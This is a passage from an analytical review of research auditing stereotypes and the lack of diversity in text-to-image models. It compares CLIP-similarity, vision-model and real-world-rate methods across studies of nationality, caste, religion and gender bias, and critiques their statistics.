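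The researchers generated three sets of images for each group. The default set (d) came from prompts like "a Nigerian person". The prompts for the stereotypical set (s) also included one of the group's visual stereotypes, and those for the non-stereotypical set (ns) instead included a visual attribute that SeeGULL doesn't associate with the group. The researchers then turned the images into CLIP vectors and calculated the average cosine similarity between each pair of sets.

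The default images of Nigerians were slightly more similar to the stereotypical set (0.9349) than to the non-stereotypical set (0.9021). The same was true of 121 of the 135 groups, far more than the 68 or so expected by chance.

The differences are small, though. The gap is 0.033 for Nigerians, just under 0.01 for Mexicans, and about 0.002 for North Koreans (0.9702 against 0.9680). The difference is reversed for Swedes (0.8428 against 0.8585) and for the Japanese.

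CLIP similarity scores are normally high. *Mind the Gap* (2022) showed that CLIP's vectors all lie in a narrow cone, so the average similarity between pairs is well above 0. *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023) found scores of 0.70 to 0.90 between different prompts for Stable Diffusion, and similarly high scores between images. A similarity of 0.90 therefore doesn't show that two sets of pictures are nearly identical, and a gap of 0.03 is a larger share of the usable range than it seems.

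A newer benchmark, *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), gives a rough idea of scale. It also uses CLIP to measure how much closer a neutral image is to a stereotypical version of the same scene than to the opposite version. The average difference was −0.003 across all 4,705 stereotypes tested, and 0.046 across the 1,831 selected because their neutral images leaned towards the stereotype. By that standard, the Nigerian gap is substantial and the North Korean gap is close to zero.

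Even a clear gap could reflect accurate depiction rather than stereotyping, because some of the visual stereotypes, such as "dark skin", describe what many members of a group really look like. Adding "dark-skinned" to "a Nigerian person" should hardly change the picture, whereas adding a random attribute may change it a lot. The default images would then resemble the stereotypical set even if the model drew Nigerians accurately. Separately testing attributes like "poor", where the default images ought to vary, would help distinguish the two explanations.

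The paper also concludes that the pull is stronger for the Global South, but the gaps don't support this. Canadians have one of the widest gaps, 0.9444 against 0.8129, while the Ethiopian gap is only 0.012. The claim relies more on the similarity between the stereotypical and non-stereotypical sets, which is 0.9609 for South Sudanese and 0.7928 for Australians, so adding an adjective changes the picture of an Australian much more than that of a South Sudanese person. In the paper's example images, "a rich Bangladeshi person" looks much like "a poor Bangladeshi person", while the rich and poor Swiss are easy to tell apart. This is arguably the more important finding, because a user who asks for a rich Bangladeshi may not get an image of one.

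CLIP similarity can't show how often such requests fail, so Dai and colleagues had a vision-language model (a model that answers questions about images) judge which of two opposite attributes each picture showed. In scenes where Qwen-Image's neutral images were always stereotypical, requests for the stereotype succeeded 97% of the time and requests for the opposite succeeded 54% of the time. Stable Diffusion 3 had the same weakness. In scenes where its own default was strongest, nearly half of the images that should have contradicted the stereotype showed it instead.

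That is good evidence that the problem persisted after version 1.4, but most of it concerns gender, race and occupation. Only 35 of the 1,831 selected stereotypes were about nationality, and for these the judge could rarely tell which attribute the picture showed. Both requests succeeded in at most 7% of cases, so we can't use the benchmark to judge whether newer models resist nationality stereotypes.

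### Dependence on the list and the annotators

The annotators could only find stereotypes that SeeGULL lists. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026) had the same problem in *SoS*, which used the same visual stereotypes to study seven image models with prompts in 14 languages. The only visual stereotype for Finnish was "sauna", and none of the models' distinctive images for Finnish prompts matched it. The models often drew snowy forest instead. Nearly half of the Turkish stereotypes were close variants of one another, such as "angry", "fiery" and "violent". Holtermann and colleagues concluded that fixed lists can be limiting, and let a vision-language model describe the images freely.

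A different criticism is that ViSAGe never compares its images with real people. *OASIS Uncovers* (Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) criticizes ViSAGe's stereotypical tendency ratio, but misdescribes it as a comparison with the general population. Its denominator actually comes from random attributes in the same group's images. The method in *OASIS Uncovers* counts an attribute as stereotyped only if it is more common in the images than in reality. Iranians have a ratio of just 1.16 in ViSAGe, which suggests almost no stereotyping, but *OASIS Uncovers* found turbans in 27.3% of Stable Diffusion 2's images of Iranians, against an estimated 0.2% in real life. The model versions differ, but a ratio averaged over a whole list of attributes can easily hide one that is badly exaggerated.

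The annotators who checked the images all lived in the United States, although they identified with different nationalities. They may recognize a sombrero as well as anyone, but judging what looks "poor" or "fashionable" depends on local knowledge. A plain cotton sari or an unpainted wall may suggest poverty to a viewer in Ohio but not to one in Dhaka. Rida Qadri, who co-wrote ViSAGe, later addressed this kind of problem in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025). The paper includes ViSAGe among the studies that measure representation without clearly defining it, and argues that people from the depicted culture should help decide what to measure.

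Jha and colleagues also tested whether software could replace the annotators. The software wrote 50 captions for each image and searched them for words from the list. When it found a stereotype, annotators had marked that stereotype as likely only 44.69% of the time. For images of Indians, it reported cows and elephants that weren't necessarily in the pictures.

Google Research's *ViSAGe* page provides the annotators' ticks and the coordinates of the boxes they drew. The coordinates could show whether annotators saw poverty in people's clothes or in the background of the Bangladeshi images.

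## Image-similarity audits of people and clothing

In a similarity audit, researchers generate one set of images for "a person" and another for, say, "a person from Egypt", and compare the two sets by the cosine similarity of their CLIP vectors. They take a high score to mean that the sets are alike. The method doesn't need a list of stereotypes like the one behind ViSAGe, so it can pick up a stereotype that nobody thought to look for, but the score doesn't show what the images have in common.

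### Two ways to compare sets of images

In their test of household objects, Bianchi and colleagues averaged the vectors in each set, then compared images with those averages. Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, instead compared every image in one set with every image in the other and averaged the scores, which takes 2,500 comparisons for two sets of 50 images.

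The choice matters more than it seems. Scale every vector to length 1, and let a and b be the average vectors of the two sets. The average of all the pairwise scores is then

S = a · b = |a| |b| cos(a, b)

The average vector of a set of nearly identical images has a length close to 1, but it is shorter when the images vary because their vectors partly cancel out. A low score between two sets can therefore mean that the sets differ from each other, or only that the images within each set vary. For example, if two sets come from the same prompt and any two of the images score 0.4 on average, the sets will also score about 0.4 against each other, even though nothing distinguishes them. Comparing the two average vectors would give a score close to 1.

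### Whom "a person" resembles

Ghosh and Caliskan prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 with "a front-facing photo of a person", both on its own and with each of six continents and 27 countries added. They repeated this set for a man, a woman and a person of nonbinary gender, which made 136 prompts and 6,800 images in total. They wrote "a person from Asia" instead of "an Asian person" because the second phrase could refer to ethnicity.

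The images of "a person" were most similar to those of people from Europe (0.71), North America (0.68) and Oceania (0.64), followed by Latin America (0.49), Asia (0.43) and Africa (0.41). Among countries, the United States (0.77) and the United Kingdom (0.76) scored highest, while Ethiopia (0.34) and Papua New Guinea (0.31) scored lowest. On visual inspection, the images of "a person" and the sets most similar to them showed light-skinned faces.

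Prompts that named only a continent produced people who resembled those from some of its countries more than others. "A person from Asia" resembled people from China (0.73) and Japan (0.72) far more than people from India (0.49) or Bangladesh (0.42). "A person from Africa" resembled a Nigerian (0.73) much more than an Egyptian (0.30). For Oceania, the scores were 0.77 for Australia and 0.31 for Papua New Guinea. Ghosh and Caliskan describe the Oceania result as the erasure of Indigenous peoples, who they say are the majority there. They are wrong about the majority, because Australia alone has more than half of the region's population. Images that matched the region's population would mostly show Australians, though some of them would be Indigenous.

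In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) reached a similar result with a different method. They wanted to find out whom image models depict when a prompt names only a profession, without assigning a race to the people in the images. They made two collections of images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL-E 2. For the first, they combined 17 ethnicity phrases with four gender phrases in prompts like "Photo portrait of a Black woman at work", producing 2,040 images from 68 prompts. For the second, each prompt named one of 146 professions and left out ethnicity and gender. "Laboratory technician" had 630 images, so the second collection would contain about 92,000 if every profession had the same number.

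An algorithm sorted the first collection into 24 clusters of similar images, and the researchers checked which cluster each profession image resembled. About 40.1% of the profession images fell into one cluster, which consisted mainly of images from prompts that asked for White or Caucasian men or left gender or ethnicity unspecified. Three of the ten main clusters had "Black" as a leading phrase, and together they accounted for 7.7% of the profession images.

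The systems differed a good deal. Black workers make up 22.1% of the workforce in the fifth of US professions where they are most common. For these professions, the clusters associated with "Black" contained 16.8% of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 16.1% from version 2 and only 4.5% from DALL-E 2. The image shares are approximate because each cluster mixes images from several ethnicity prompts. Luccioni and colleagues also tested 11 popular models that other developers had built on Stable Diffusion. The diversity of their images varied with the later training, so audit results for the original model may not hold for models built on it.

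The April 2026 benchmark *BiasIG* suggests that later models improved unevenly. It covers eight models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Stable Cascade, but none from the 3.5 or FLUX families. All except version 1.5 were fairly balanced by sex but still did badly on racial diversity.

### Sexualized images of women

Stable Diffusion's safety filter replaces images it classifies as sexual with black squares. Ghosh and Caliskan requested 150 images of women from Colombia, Venezuela and Peru, and the filter replaced 17 of them, although they had asked only for front-facing photos. They then ran their images through a separate detector, which scores each picture in five categories, including "sexy" and "neutral".

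The average "sexy" score was 0.77 for images of women from Venezuela, 0.73 for Colombia, 0.63 for Peru and 0.62 for Mexico. It was 0.26 for "a woman" with no country, 0.32 for the United States, 0.16 for the United Kingdom and 0.13 for Japan. Most images of American and European women were headshots. Images with high scores showed the body and emphasized breasts and hips.

The paper's abstract adds Indian and Egyptian women to the list, but the evidence for them is weaker. The Indian score, 0.39, is only a little above the American one, and the Egyptian score, 0.28, is below it. Ghosh and Caliskan count an image as sexualized when its "sexy" score exceeds its "neutral" score. Of the 11 countries in their published table, only the four Latin American ones meet that standard on average.

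The values are also hard to interpret. The authors describe the detector's output as probabilities, which shouldn't add up to more than 1 if each image belongs to one category, but the two averages for Colombia add up to 1.24. The ranking of countries is therefore more trustworthy than the values themselves, and the difference between Venezuela and Japan is large enough to hold even if the values are quite inaccurate.

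### The same clothes for every activity

In *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025) tested for exoticism, a term from earlier research with Indian users. A model exoticizes a culture when it overuses some of the culture's features regardless of the prompt's other details, making its depiction less accurate. The researchers asked for full-body images of people doing everyday things, which, unlike portraits, can show whether someone's clothes suit the occasion.

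The researchers used SDXL between March and May 2025. Their prompts combined a country with an activity, as in "Person from Libya getting groceries". The other activities were being at home, working, cooking, hiking, taking a flight and playing soccer, tennis or golf. They chose 13 countries from the "Global South", a common label for the poorer countries of Latin America, Africa, Asia and Oceania. These were India, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Papua New Guinea, Egypt, Ethiopia, Tunisia, Sudan, Libya, Venezuela, Colombia, Honduras and Mexico. The United States, the United Kingdom and Australia represented the "Global North".

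The audit generated 25 images for each prompt and compared them with baseline images from prompts such as "Person from Libya". If the model dresses people for the activity, the images should look less like the baseline and the similarity score should fall. The average score was 0.40 for the Global North and 0.74 for the Global South.

| Country | At home | At work | Cooking | Sports | Average, all activities |
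|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| UK | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Australia | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Colombia | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Egypt | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mexico | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Sudan | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Papua New Guinea | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

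The Global North and Global South scores hardly overlap. The highest Global North score for any activity is Australia's 0.52 for cooking, and only three of the 91 Global South scores are 0.52 or lower.

The images show the clothing behind the similarity scores. Mexicans wore sombreros to play soccer, hike, cook and sit at home. Egyptians wore the nemes, the striped headcloth of the pharaohs, in the kitchen and on a plane. People from Papua New Guinea were shirtless and wore face paint, even at work. Sudanese people wore white robes and turbans, which the researchers acknowledge are common in Sudan, though people there wear other clothes too. Americans and Britons wore aprons for cooking, polo shirts for golf and office clothes for work. The researchers also made one image per prompt with DALL-E 3, through ChatGPT. The examples they show include a Mexican wearing a sombrero at work.

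It is less clear that the scores measure what the pictures show. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the low American scores to clothes that change with the activity, but the formula for pairwise scores shows that they would also be low if the baseline images already varied a lot among themselves. They may have, since Ghosh and Caliskan had found that in version 2.1 the similarity scores within the American set had a variance of at least 0.1, against less than 0.01 for Egypt, Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Papua New Guinea. The 2025 paper lacks the obvious control, a score for the baseline images against one another, so 0.40 against 0.74 shows that the images of Americans are more varied, but not that the activity causes the variation.

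The scores for being at home add to the doubt. People don't need special clothes at home, so those images should be closer to the baseline than images of sport. They are closer for the five Global South countries in the table, but further away for the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Something other than clothing, perhaps the room itself, must be lowering these scores.

The choice of countries limits how far the result generalizes. The authors picked the Global South countries partly because earlier studies had reported bias against them, and the Global North countries because Stable Diffusion's default person resembles people from there. Japan, Brazil or Poland might have scored anywhere between 0.40 and 0.74. The number of images is also uncertain. The main text gives 25 per prompt, which would make 12,000 images for the 480 prompts, but the appendix describes running each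 prompt twice, for a total of 960.

### Indigenous people, caste and religion

The study's most telling examples compare groups within one country, as do the two Australian houses in Leaver and Srdarov's tests. When Ghosh and colleagues added "Indigenous" to the prompts for Americans and Australians, the clothes became traditional whatever the activity, and the settings changed too. The images showed Americans and Australians working at desks, but Indigenous people working outdoors with sticks. Australians socialized in an apartment, while Indigenous Australians socialized on the ground outside. In images of a session of parliament, Americans sat in a chamber and Indigenous Americans gathered around a fire.

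When the researchers then asked for caps, Americans wore baseball caps, but Indigenous Americans still wore feathered headgear. This is another case of stereotypical pull, like the hut that Bianchi and colleagues got when they asked for an African man's mansion. Luccioni and colleagues had also found many stereotypical Native American headdresses while browsing their images, although their identity prompts all described people at work.

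Within India, the authors compared images of Brahmins, the highest group in the caste hierarchy, with images of Dalits, the lowest. The images showed a Brahmin student in a well-furnished room and a Dalit student in a drab room with a low table. A Brahmin professor taught in a classroom, while a Dalit professor taught outdoors with students sitting on the ground. At a temple, the Brahmin stood inside and the Dalit outside, which matches the old practice of barring Dalits from temples.

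To study religion, the researchers compared images of Hindus and Muslims. A Muslim surgeon wore a religious skullcap, while a Hindu surgeon wore a scrub cap. A Muslim bowler in the national cricket team also wore a skullcap, though Muslims have often bowled for India without one. The word "Muslim" also changed a schoolboy into a girl in a headscarf. People from India's north-east repeatedly appeared in red, which the researchers can't explain.

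The researchers report no similarity scores or counts for these cases. They generated 25 Stable Diffusion images for each prompt but show only one from each side of the comparison, so readers can't tell whether the cap request failed in all 25 images or only a few. The researchers all grew up in India, which helps them recognize what the temple scene shows, but they say they can't identify the visual details particular to each Indigenous community.

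### Scenes in twelve countries

Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, tested a wider range of prompts. They compared prompts like "breakfast" with versions that named a country, like "breakfast in Ethiopia", using the two most populous countries on each continent except Antarctica. They generated 250 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1 and DALL-E 2, averaged the CLIP vectors of each set, and measured the distance between the averages, where 0 means no change. They avoided adjectives like "Ethiopian" because those filled the images with flags.

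For most scenes, images for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Papua New Guinea were furthest from the default images, whose prompts named no country. The closest country was usually the United States in Stable Diffusion and Germany in DALL-E 2. Clothing prompts showed the same pattern. For "a man in a business attire" in Stable Diffusion, adding Ethiopia or Papua New Guinea moved the images by 0.32, Nigeria by 0.31 and the United States by 0.02. These distances reflect the man's skin and the room behind him as well as his clothes. Business suits look much the same in Addis Ababa and Chicago, so the clothes should have changed little, but a user who names a country is asking for some change in the person and the setting.

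Even for "a man in an ethnic dress", the United States was closest, at 0.06. Similarly, adding "in North America" had hardly changed the images of household objects.

The places category bears on whether nationality words matter less when the prompt already implies a specific scene, a question raised by the example of the nurse in the unchanged hospital. For a gym, a shopping mall and an auditorium, adding a country's name never moved Stable Diffusion's images more than 0.04 from the default. Adding Ethiopia moved the images by 0.37 for a kitchen and 0.36 for a garage. The effect therefore depends heavily on the scene, but it is less clear that specificity is the reason, because "kitchen" is no vaguer than "gym". Gyms are not inherently resistant to stereotypes either, since DALL-E 2's images of a gym in Papua New Guinea were 0.35 from the default.

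### How reliable is CLIP as a measure?

CLIP scores can be compared fairly between countries only if CLIP distinguishes people and clothes equally well everywhere. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, tested this on photographs of real people from FairFace, a dataset designed to balance seven racial and ethnic groups. Pairs of photographs of White people had an average similarity of 0.573, while the average was above 0.62 for Indian, East Asian and Southeast Asian people.

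CLIP's similarity scores therefore tend to be biased upward for some groups, unless the photographs of White people happened to be more varied. The difference is about 0.05, while the gap in the exoticism study is 0.34. To explain the whole gap, the bias would have to be about seven times larger for SDXL's full-body images than for the FairFace photographs. That is unlikely, though the FairFace test doesn't rule it out for Papua New Guineans, because the dataset has no category for them.

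A more serious problem is that one score mixes several features. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers varied one feature of synthetic faces at a time and found that facial expression could influence CLIP's social judgments more than age did. If the people in one country's images smile and those in another's don't, part of the measured difference may come from the smiles. Ghosh and colleagues illustrate their method with one pair of images that differs only in background and scores 0.91, and another that differs in both clothes and background and scores 0.37. They show no pair that differs only in clothes, so readers can't tell from the example how much clothes contribute. For a related reason, Luccioni and colleagues used BLIP, a vision-language model, instead of CLIP's image encoder. They took BLIP's vectors while asking it about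 the person's appearance, which kept the focus on the person.

Ghosh and Caliskan acknowledge that their results might show CLIP's biases instead of Stable Diffusion's. They argue that the measure is appropriate because Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP embeddings. The 2025 paper repeats this argument and says that CLIP "does not introduce additional bias".

The reply doesn't answer the objection. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder to read the prompt, while the audits use an image encoder to compare the pictures. Ghosh and Caliskan also assume that version 2.1 uses OpenAI's text encoder, but Wu and colleagues note that it uses OpenCLIP's. If the generator and the measure did share every component, they would also share the same limitations. An encoder that doesn't distinguish between two Sudanese robes will score them as identical no matter what produced them.

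CLIP's biases may still help to explain the images. Wolfe and Caliskan found that CLIP scored the caption "a photo of a person" above captions that named a race or ethnicity for 47.9% of White people, but for at most 5.0% of Black, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian or Latino people. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) found a weaker version of this pattern. CLIP scored "a photo of a person" above "a photo of a white person" for 51% and 54% of White faces in two datasets, but for only 33% in a third. If Stable Diffusion's text encoder has a similar association, the word "person" would steer the model towards White faces. That would explain a real skew in the images, but it wouldn't make the measurement of that skew more accurate.

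Checks that don't rely on CLIP are more convincing. Ghosh and Caliskan also rated pairs of images by eye on a five-step scale and report close agreement with the scores (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect). On that scale, Stable Diffusion's default person was "very similar" to an American and "somewhat dissimilar" to an Ethiopian. They did the rating themselves and may have known which prompts the images came from. Naik and Nushi paid three crowd workers to label each image. The workers classed at least 70% of the people in images for "person" as White in both Stable Diffusion 1 and DALL-E 2. Together with the BLIP clusters, this result makes the White default a secure finding.

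The finding about clothes has less support of this kind. Ghosh and colleagues looked for outfits that differed only in colour, because these could have misled the scores, and found none. They didn't count how many of the Mexicans in the images wore sombreros.

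## Audits that use a vision model to describe houses, roads and people

A vision-language model can count details such as sombreros in thousands of images faster than people can. Researchers show the model one image at a time, ask a fixed question with a fixed list of answers ("What type of road or terrain is visible?") and add up the answers by country. Unlike a CLIP similarity score, this gives figures that readers can picture, such as the share of cars on dirt roads. But the model sometimes answers wrongly, and fixed questions miss anything they don't cover, as does ViSAGe's fixed list of stereotypes.

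### GeoDiv's questions and scales

Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026) applied this method to 160,000 images in *GeoDiv*. They used the prompt "a photo of a [object] in [country]" with ten objects (backyard, bag, car, chair, cooking pot, dog, house, plate of food, storefront and stove) and 16 countries. They generated 250 images per combination with each of four models: Stable Diffusion 2.1, 3 Medium and 3.5 Large, and FLUX.1-dev. Naming a country in the prompt is partly a request for local scenery.

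Five language models suggested questions about each object, and a sixth merged their lists. A separate set of questions about the background applied to every object. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered the questions for each image. The researchers had it first check whether the feature was visible, to discourage guessing. They also let it choose several answers or "none of the above", which it did for 2.6% of the image-question pairs.

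Gemini also rated each image on two scales:

| Score | Affluence of the whole scene | Maintenance of the object |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Impoverished | Severely damaged |
| 2 | Low | Poor |
| 3 | Moderate | Moderate |
| 4 | High | Well maintained |
| 5 | Luxury | Excellent |

The two ratings can differ widely. An intact clay pot on muddy ground in Nigeria got 1 for affluence and 4 for maintenance, while a dusty sports car in Egypt got 5 and 2.

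To measure how much the images for one prompt vary, Basu and colleagues calculated a diversity score for each question:

diversity = (exp(H) − 1) / (n − 1), where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here n is the number of possible answers, pᵢ is the share of answer i, and H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread. The score is 0 if every image gets the same answer and 1 if all the answers are equally common.

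The road question has four possible answers: paved road, dirt or gravel road, natural ground, and tiled surface. Suppose 77% of a country's cars are on dirt roads and 23% on paved ones. H is then about 0.54 and exp(H) is about 1.71, so the images vary as much as if they showed 1.71 equally common types of road. The diversity score is (1.71 − 1) / 3, or about 0.24.

The score would be the same if 77% of the roads were paved and 23% were dirt, though the country would look very different. A perfect score would require a quarter of all cars to stand on tiled courtyards, which isn't true of any country. The score therefore measures variety, not accuracy, and the answers it is calculated from are often more informative.

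### Roads, houses and stoves

Across the four models, 77% of the car images for Nigeria had a dirt or gravel road in the background, while 85% of the US images had a paved road. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, 99% of Egyptian houses were stone and 88% of British houses were brick. Brick is a reasonable default for Britain, but most Egyptians live in buildings of brick and concrete.

The dirt roads are harder to judge because much of Nigeria's road network is unpaved, but its cars are concentrated in cities, where more of the roads are paved. GeoDE, a collection of real photographs that Basu and colleagues used for comparison, includes 203 images of cars in Nigeria, so researchers could ask the same question about the roads in them.

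In Stable Diffusion 3 images, houses in Egypt, Nigeria and India always stood on dirt or gravel, while American houses always stood on grass. In version 3.5, stoves had several burners in images for the United States and Britain but only one in images for India, Nigeria and Egypt. Dense buildings appeared in the background of 57% of the images for India and 17% of those for the United Arab Emirates.

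Many household objects also appeared outdoors. In version 2.1, 84% of stoves and 99% of cooking pots were outside, compared with 7% and 4% in the real photographs. The share of stoves outdoors fell to 42% in version 3.5 and 12% in FLUX.1. These figures combine all 16 countries, and the study had no prompts without a country, so it can't show whether naming a country causes the model to place stoves outdoors or it would do so anyway.

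Some of the uniformity has little to do with nationality. Whatever the country, the models rarely depicted crowds, depicted water in only 3.4% of images and nearly always showed food on round white plates.

### Which countries look poor

The images for India, Nigeria and Colombia averaged 2.31 for affluence and 3.34 for maintenance, while those for Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom averaged 3.53 and 4.30. This partly reflects real differences in income, but Colombia is among the three countries that look poorest in the images even though its income per person is higher than that of Indonesia, the Philippines or Egypt, which are also in the study.

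The choice of model affected how affluent the images looked at least as much as the country did. Average affluence was 3.82 for FLUX.1 and 2.41 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, a difference of 1.41 points. The richest-looking and poorest-looking groups of countries differed by 1.22 points. For houses in Nigeria, affluence rose from 1.74 in Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 2.18 in version 3 and 4.15 in FLUX.1.

A higher rating doesn't mean the Nigerian houses are more realistic. Basu and colleagues found that FLUX.1 drew similar houses for Nigeria, India, Britain and the United States, with several storeys, a porch and a neat lawn. It replaced the rural poverty in version 2.1's images with something like an American suburb. Nationality still had some effect. FLUX.1 usually put cars on paved surfaces, but it tended to put cars in Nigeria and Egypt on unpaved ones.

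### How reliable are Gemini's answers?

The researchers compared Gemini's answers to 240 questions about 120 images with the majority answers of three crowd workers, and 86% matched. Random errors at that rate couldn't produce the contrast between Nigerian and American roads. Systematic errors are harder to rule out. Gemini might, for example, mistake dusty asphalt for dirt more often in images of some countries than others, and the check included too few images per country (seven or eight) to detect this.

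Three residents of each country except Nigeria and Turkey, where the researchers couldn't find participants, rated 40 images of their own country for affluence and maintenance. The average rank correlation with Gemini's ratings was 0.76 for affluence and 0.69 for maintenance (1 would mean the same order). Correlations ranged from 0.90 for the affluence of Mexican images to 0.37 for the maintenance of British ones. The images without local raters included the Nigerian ones, which were among the poorest-looking in the study.

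A rank correlation shows whether Gemini and the residents put the images in the same order, not whether they gave them the same scores. If Indian raters had scored every image one point higher than Gemini did, the correlation for India would still be 0.89. And because residents rated only their own country, the check can't show that a 2 in India means the same as a 2 in Japan. The comparison between countries depends on Gemini applying the same standard everywhere, which remains untested. (Later studies of residents' views of houses and streets address part of this problem.)

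### Comparison with real photographs

The photographs in GeoDE, which came from people in many countries, were more varied than the generated images. The diversity score for the objects' appearance was 0.60 for the photographs and 0.44 for the generated images. The scores were 0.42 and 0.31 for backgrounds, and 0.61 and 0.34 for maintenance. Even the photographs scored well below 1, and the generated images' background score was about three-quarters of theirs. However, the comparison includes no photographs from India or the United States, and only 12 houses from China and 20 from Egypt.

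A developer who tried to maximize the diversity score could make the images less realistic. Stable Diffusion 2.1's images of cars in Indonesia scored 0.85 for diversity, while photographs of real cars there scored 0.49. The photographs mostly showed ordinary mid-range cars in cities, but the model added rustic, vintage and decaying ones.

Basu and colleagues also had Gemini rate how strongly images reflected local culture, from 1 (globalized) to 5 (deeply rooted in the culture). Real photographs averaged 1.87, compared with 3.28 for version 2.1, 2.79 for version 3 and 2.66 for FLUX.1. We would expect this if the models exoticize countries, since most real chairs and bags don't show where they come from. The evidence is weaker than for the other ratings, because Gemini's scores had an average correlation of only 0.41 with residents' scores, so the researchers limited the comparison to the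 six countries where agreement was best.

### Are richer countries shown with more variety?

GeoDiv averaged four kinds of diversity (object, background, affluence and maintenance) for each country. India had the lowest score, 0.337, and the next lowest were Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, at 0.362 to 0.368. Nigeria was in the middle with 0.388, and Egypt had the highest score, 0.411, followed closely by Colombia. For objects and places, these results don't support critics' frequent claim that image models show richer countries with more variety than poorer ones.

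The correlation between diversity and GDP was weakly negative, at −0.27 for total GDP and −0.28 for GDP per person, so richer countries were shown with slightly less variety. With only 16 countries, a correlation must be about 0.5 in either direction to be statistically significant by the usual test, so this result could easily be due to chance. It is better evidence against a strong positive link between wealth and variety than for a negative one.

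The scoring method may partly explain this. Half of the score comes from affluence and maintenance, so a country whose houses and cars all look tidy scores lower for lack of variety. That uniformity may sometimes be accurate. Nearly every street in a rich country is paved, and a model that draws the streets that way will score low on the road question.

The exoticism study's similarity scores (0.74 for the Global South, 0.40 for the Global North) don't contradict this, because they concern people, while GeoDiv's prompts mention only objects and places. A model could vary Americans' clothes and still put every American house on a lawn. For houses and roads, the more important inequality seems to be that the uniform image shows a lawn for Americans and bare earth for Nigerians.

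### Comparing attributes with real-world rates

GeoDiv measures variety within each country's images but doesn't check whether a feature is more common in them than in real life. Dehdashtian and colleagues tried to do that for people. Their stereotype score is

score = max(0, share in the images − share in reality)

For Stable Diffusion 2's turbans on Iranians, that is 27.3 − 0.2, or 27.1. The score can't fall below 0.

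The researchers generated 2,000 images for each nationality with Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev, and used ChatGPT to suggest attributes to look for. CLIP then compared each image with two sentences, one describing the attribute's presence and the other its absence, and chose the closer one. These are some of the shares, in per cent:

| Attribute | Reference rate | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1 |
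|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian with a turban | 0.2 | 27.3 | 69.0 | 38.2 |
| Iranian shown as a man | 50 | 98.0 | 99.8 | 83.6 |
| Indian shown as a man | 51 | 78.5 | 78.1 | 31.6 |
| Indian with a bindi or tilak (forehead mark) | 50 (assumed) | 61.7 | 59.3 | 86.7 |
| Mexican with a sombrero | 50 (assumed) | 56.6 | 17.6 | 58.6 |
| Mexican with a moustache | 25 (assumed) | 77.8 | 34.1 | 84.7 |

Dehdashtian and colleagues conclude that newer models generally have lower stereotype scores but still produce many stereotypes. Averaged over the 15 attributes in their comparison, the scores are about 29 for Stable Diffusion 2 and 24 for each of the other two models, a modest improvement. Results also vary by nationality. Version 3 did best on Mexicans, averaging about 9, and worst on Iranians, averaging about 55.

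The scores for clothing are much less reliable than the shares behind them. When the researchers couldn't find statistics for an item of clothing, they assumed that 50% of people wear it. FLUX.1 shows 58.6% of Mexicans in sombreros but scores only 8.6, because the score is the difference from that 50%. With a more realistic reference rate of 1%, the score would be 57.6. The turban figures don't have this problem, and they rose between version 2 and version 3.

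The one-sided formula can also hide a change. FLUX.1 scores 0 for showing Indians as men because it shows them as men less than half the time. It also adds a bindi or tilak far more often than the older models, so its typical Indian person may have changed from a man to a woman with a mark on her forehead.

CLIP's mistakes add some uncertainty to these results. The version used in this study identified hats correctly 96% of the time and beards 83% of the time on a large set of celebrity photographs, but the researchers didn't test it on turbans, sombreros or bindis. *BiasIG* found that CLIP chose the right age group for only 37.9% of 1,000 generated images, which casts some doubt on the shares of "old" Iranians. The two studies used different age categories and possibly different versions of CLIP.

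Dehdashtian and colleagues also suggest that stereotypes are worse for nationalities with a smaller presence online. Average scores were highest for Iran, with 78 million internet users, and lowest for India, with 881 million. But three countries are too few to separate the effect of the number of users from that of other differences between them. Mexico has only slightly more users than Iran, yet version 3's results for the two were very different.

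### When a nationality changes the gender balance

Men made up 78% of the doctors in images from Stable Diffusion 3, rising to 98% for "Indian doctor" and 100% for "Iranian doctor". The researchers suspect that, after years of criticism, developers balanced the training data for doctors in general but not for every combination of profession and nationality. They have no evidence about the training data to confirm this.

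*BiasIG* found a similar effect with racial terms in SDXL Turbo, a faster version of SDXL. Women made up 51% of tennis players when the prompt didn't mention race, but 40% of Black players, 35% of East Asian players and 22% of South Asian players. The paper describes every group except South Asians as balanced, which seems inconsistent with the 35% for East Asians. A user who adds an identity term to make the images more diverse may therefore get fewer women.

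### Are newer models better?

GeoDiv found that overall diversity declined in newer models, though not equally in every respect:

| Images | Object diversity | Background diversity | Overall diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

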